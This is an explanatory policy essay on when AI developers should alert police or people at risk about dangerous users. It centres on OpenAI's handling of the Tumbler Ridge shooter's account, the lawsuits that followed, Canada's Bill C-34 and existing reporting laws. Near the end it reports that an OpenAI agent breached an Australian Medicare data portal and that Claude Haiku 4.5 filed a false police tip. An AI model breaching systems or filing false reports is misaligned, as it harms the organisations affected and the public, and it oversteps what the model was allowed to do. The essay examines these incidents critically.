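Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the government's AI task force also told developers in October to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models. Rogue behaviour is a different problem from misuse, such as a customer using an obedient model to run a scam.

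The results may vary even within the accord's scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap these pieces describe is real, although both come from people whose firms sell audits and who would gain from such rules.

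An audit of misuse reporting could be simple. Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 of Anthropic's 1.45 million bans at random and found that 30 were mistakes. The estimated error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point. That would imply roughly 43,500 mistaken bans in six months, compared with the 1,700 that Anthropic overturned on appeal. The auditor would have to read conversations from only a small sample of users, and could work under the same confidentiality rules as the company's staff.

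For case reports, the auditor could compare the prompts with the published posts and check whether the evidence supported the attribution. It would also need to see cases that OpenAI had investigated but decided not to publish. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether the company exposes campaigns against itself more readily than campaigns against other people.

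## When a developer should tell the police or the people at risk

A company that rightly bans a user can still make one of its most serious mistakes by not telling anyone about them. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The Tumbler Ridge case began with conversations in ChatGPT, not with a published text that someone traced back to it. But a developer that traced a threatening letter to one of its accounts would also know something alarming about a customer and have to decide whom to tell, as OpenAI did. The case has shaped what governments and the public expect a company to do with such knowledge.

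### What happened before and after the shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning".

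Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured another 27 people. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

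Nobody can know whether an earlier referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable and had been called to her home after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). She had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. A report from OpenAI might have led an officer to connect these signs, or police might have kept it on file for eight months without acting on it.

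On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user who poses an imminent risk might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases and that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it now. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

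OpenAI had begun to revise the criteria "several months" before the letter, so it had probably loosened them before the shooting. If so, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned for violence and found one that met the new criteria for a referral. O'Leary does not mention any such check. A company that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it closed under the old one, which would take far less work than screening every user.

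Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and Solomon said that OpenAI's commitments did not go far enough. The commitments were also voluntary, so OpenAI could change its criteria again.

### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in federal court in California. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty of the cases were filed in September, and Eby blamed them on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

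OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases, since they concern the province's police, schools and mental-health services (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quoting the motions). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that it did because ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the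 First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient and has training in judging danger, while OpenAI's reviewers could see only an account. The *Tarasoff* duty also concerns a particular person in danger, and it is unclear whether Van Rootselaar named anyone. The comparison with a book is also imperfect, because no publisher has staff who read a customer's private thoughts about violence and debate whether to call the police. The First Amendment argument looks stronger against a claim that ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker, which one victim's family made in a Canadian court in March, than against a claim that OpenAI's employees should have called the police.

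A California judge has ordered the conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Their release should let outsiders judge whether the worried employees or their bosses read the conversations correctly, although everyone will read them knowing about the shooting. The order does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

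### What Canada has proposed

When OpenAI reviewed the account, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and it has not passed one since. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would require a regulated chatbot service to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to immediate help from a person. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP about signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

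Companies would also have to publish a description of how they notify the police, as the law firm BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026) explains. But DLA Piper's briefing, *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), notes that the transparency rules require companies to disclose their policies and statistics but not to report incidents. A company could therefore publish a high threshold for referrals, follow it and still comply with these rules. The guidelines might discourage this, depending on what they say and how firmly the regulator applies them.

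The bill leaves many such details to future regulations, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for deferring dozens of key issues in this way. British Columbia's attorney general said that the bill fell short of what the province wanted. On 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass, but DLA Piper warns that it may take years for all of its provisions to come into force.

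### Reporting rules that already exist

The clearest reporting duty in the United States covers child sexual abuse images. Providers must report the images they know about but don't have to search for them. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over these reports.

This system works partly because the evidence is often in the file, and because one body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, receives the reports and passes them to the right police force. A conversation about violence is much harder to judge, because the same words could come from a crime writer, a frightened teenager or a killer. No equivalent national centre sorts reports of these conversations before they reach the police.

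US law mostly allows, rather than requires, companies to report threats to life. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose the contents of communications to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. If the Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, a developer may use this exception but does not have to. The Act's definition of a government body includes only American ones, so a developer that wanted to send a conversation to the RCMP, or to the person in danger, might need another legal basis, such as the user's consent to its terms.

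The emergency exception also helps explain why a company might insist on an "imminent" threat. Eight months before the shooting, it would have been hard to say that OpenAI had to disclose the conversations without delay. Companies may therefore need clearer legal permission to use a lower threshold for referrals.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may already have happened or may only be likely, and the danger need not be imminent. If these rules had applied to Van Rootselaar's conversations, OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify not reporting them. It is less clear when a private chat with an AI model counts as hosting.

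| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must or may do | Must it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child-abuse reporting law | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material and some related crimes | Must report to the national centre | No |
| US emergency exception | Good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | May disclose to a US government body | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Must promptly inform the authorities | No |
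| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | A user expresses an intention to cause death or serious harm | Must interrupt and direct the user to human help; guidelines on telling the police to follow | No general duty |

### Whether recognising an output creates knowledge

A developer should not usually acquire new obligations by recognising its own outputs. Most of these duties depend on what a company knows, and a watermark does not show that a picture depicts a crime or that the person who made it plans one.

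Suppose someone uploads an abusive image of a child to a developer's public checker. If the software looks only for a watermark and deletes the file, the company probably does not have actual knowledge of what the image shows, but it does if an employee opens the file. Similarly, the company would learn about a threat in a letter when someone read the letter or the account's conversations. The watermark would only help it find the right account.

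Companies could respond by monitoring users less. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong argument because OpenAI flagged the account and had people review it. If OpenAI had never scanned for violence, the plaintiffs could not cite the reviewers' recommendation or say that the company's leaders ignored a warning. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that every review creates evidence against the company. Deleting conversations immediately or processing them in sealed hardware would reduce its legal risk while protecting privacy, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason mattered more.

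Avoiding knowledge is not a complete defence. Courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, and a plaintiff could argue that failing to look was itself negligent. A company that receives a credible complaint from outside also has some knowledge, whether or not it scans anything. The Next Web mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of ignoring three warnings about a dangerous user, one of them its own flag for a possible mass-casualty attack.

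Legislators can reduce developers' incentive to avoid looking for threats. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting services do not lose their protection from liability merely because they investigate illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A similar rule could protect a developer that looked for threats, followed a published procedure and recorded its reasons. The drawback is that it might have protected OpenAI from some of the families now suing it. To be fair to them, the protection would have to depend on a reasonable threshold, set or approved by someone outside the company.

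### Eighty real planners and ten thousand false referrals

A low threshold for reporting is difficult because false flags can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a developer has one billion users, of whom 100 are planning to kill someone. Its system flags 80 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, which would be an extremely low error rate for judging people's intentions. The developer then has 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

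If a developer sent every flag to the police, only about one referral in 126 would concern someone actually planning harm. For half the referrals to be right, the developer's system could wrongly flag no more than one user in 12.5 million.

Human review can improve these figures a great deal. The table gives results for two groups of reviewers. The strict group forwards 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, while the cautious group forwards 95% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones.

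| Approach | Real planners referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every flag | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Strict reviewers | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Cautious reviewers | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |

The cautious reviewers catch four more planners than the strict ones, but they also send 800 more innocent people to the police. If officers could stop one attack for every four planners they heard about, the cautious reviewers would prevent one more attack. The right threshold depends heavily on what the police do with a referral, because many people would accept 800 polite doorstep conversations to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would accept 800 armed raids.

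These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with real ones while OpenAI keeps its count of referrals private. The most useful figures would be how many referrals it made and how many the police found serious, although even the police would not always know whether they had prevented harm.

Many of the 10,000 would not be planning an attack but would be in distress and could use help. That is a good reason to respond to them, but not necessarily by sending a police officer.

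### Wrongful visits and lost candour

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the developer does not. OpenAI's reviewers apparently had to decide from the account alone whether the danger was credible and imminent, while local police knew about the fire. Neither had all the information, and nobody can put it together if a developer has to be sure by itself before it reports. Failing to report a real threat could also lead to a child's murder, which is far worse than an unnecessary police visit that an innocent person can recover from.

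Some wrongful referrals do lasting damage. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. A mistaken report of planned violence could be more dangerous, because officers may arrive expecting an armed suspect and find someone in a mental-health crisis.

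A lower threshold may also make people less willing to talk. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, which gives it a chance to calm them down and point them to help. If that person expects a police visit, they may say nothing or use a model that runs on their own computer. More careful review also reduces privacy because more people read private conversations, which is why the two users in the Law360 story are suing OpenAI.

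Some evidence from therapy suggests that this effect could be serious. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times after *Tarasoff*. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and other differences between states may explain part of the result. ChatGPT also cannot turn patients away as a therapist can. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting must save lives.

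A developer can avoid some of this conflict by using different thresholds for different responses. Bill C-34's requirement to direct users to human help suits a low threshold, since a novelist who receives a helpline number loses very little. A specialist could review the more worrying cases. If a specific sign of danger remained after that review, the developer could go to the police, even if it did not know the date or the target. It could send only the relevant messages, say how confident it was and explain what it could not check. This would help an officer choose between a quiet conversation and something more forceful.

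Under such a system, OpenAI should probably have reported Van Rootselaar. Several trained employees reportedly saw a real danger, and the company now says it would refer the account. When managers want to overrule reviewers who recommend a referral, the company should at least get a second opinion from an outside specialist and record the reasons for its decision.

### Telling the people at risk

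Telling the police does not always protect the person in danger. In the events that led to the *Tarasoff* ruling, a therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained his patient and then let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff, and the patient killed her.

Victims of other kinds of misuse can often protect themselves if they know about it. A company can change its passwords after a break-in, and someone whose name appears on fake articles can tell the editors. A dissident in Hui Bo's position, facing thousands of false complaints, could show a platform the developer's warning when appealing a restriction. These people need to know what happened, when, and what they can do about it, but they do not usually need the customer's name, which may belong to another victim, such as the owner of a stolen API key.

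A developer sometimes has reason to delay a warning. The police may need a few days before a suspect learns of an investigation, and a clumsy warning about a violent partner could put someone in more danger. Fraudsters will also imitate these warnings, so people need a way to confirm that a message came from the developer. None of these reasons justifies putting off the decision indefinitely.

A 2026 incident suggests that developers can be slow to notify victims even when the case is fairly simple. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident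 "completely unacceptable".

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Nobody seems to have acted on the tip, which was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These failures came from the companies' own agents, so the developers had no malicious customer to identify, and the affected organisations were easy to contact. If notice can take two or three months even in cases like these, a private person targeted by a customer may wait much longer or never be told.

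Data protection law offers a model for a deadline. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A similar deadline for serious AI misuse could start once the developer had confirmed what happened and could identify the victim. This would not speed up detection, and slow detection seems to have been part of the delay in Philadelphia. Each notice should therefore give the dates of the incident and its discovery, so that a company could not conceal how long it took to notice the problem.
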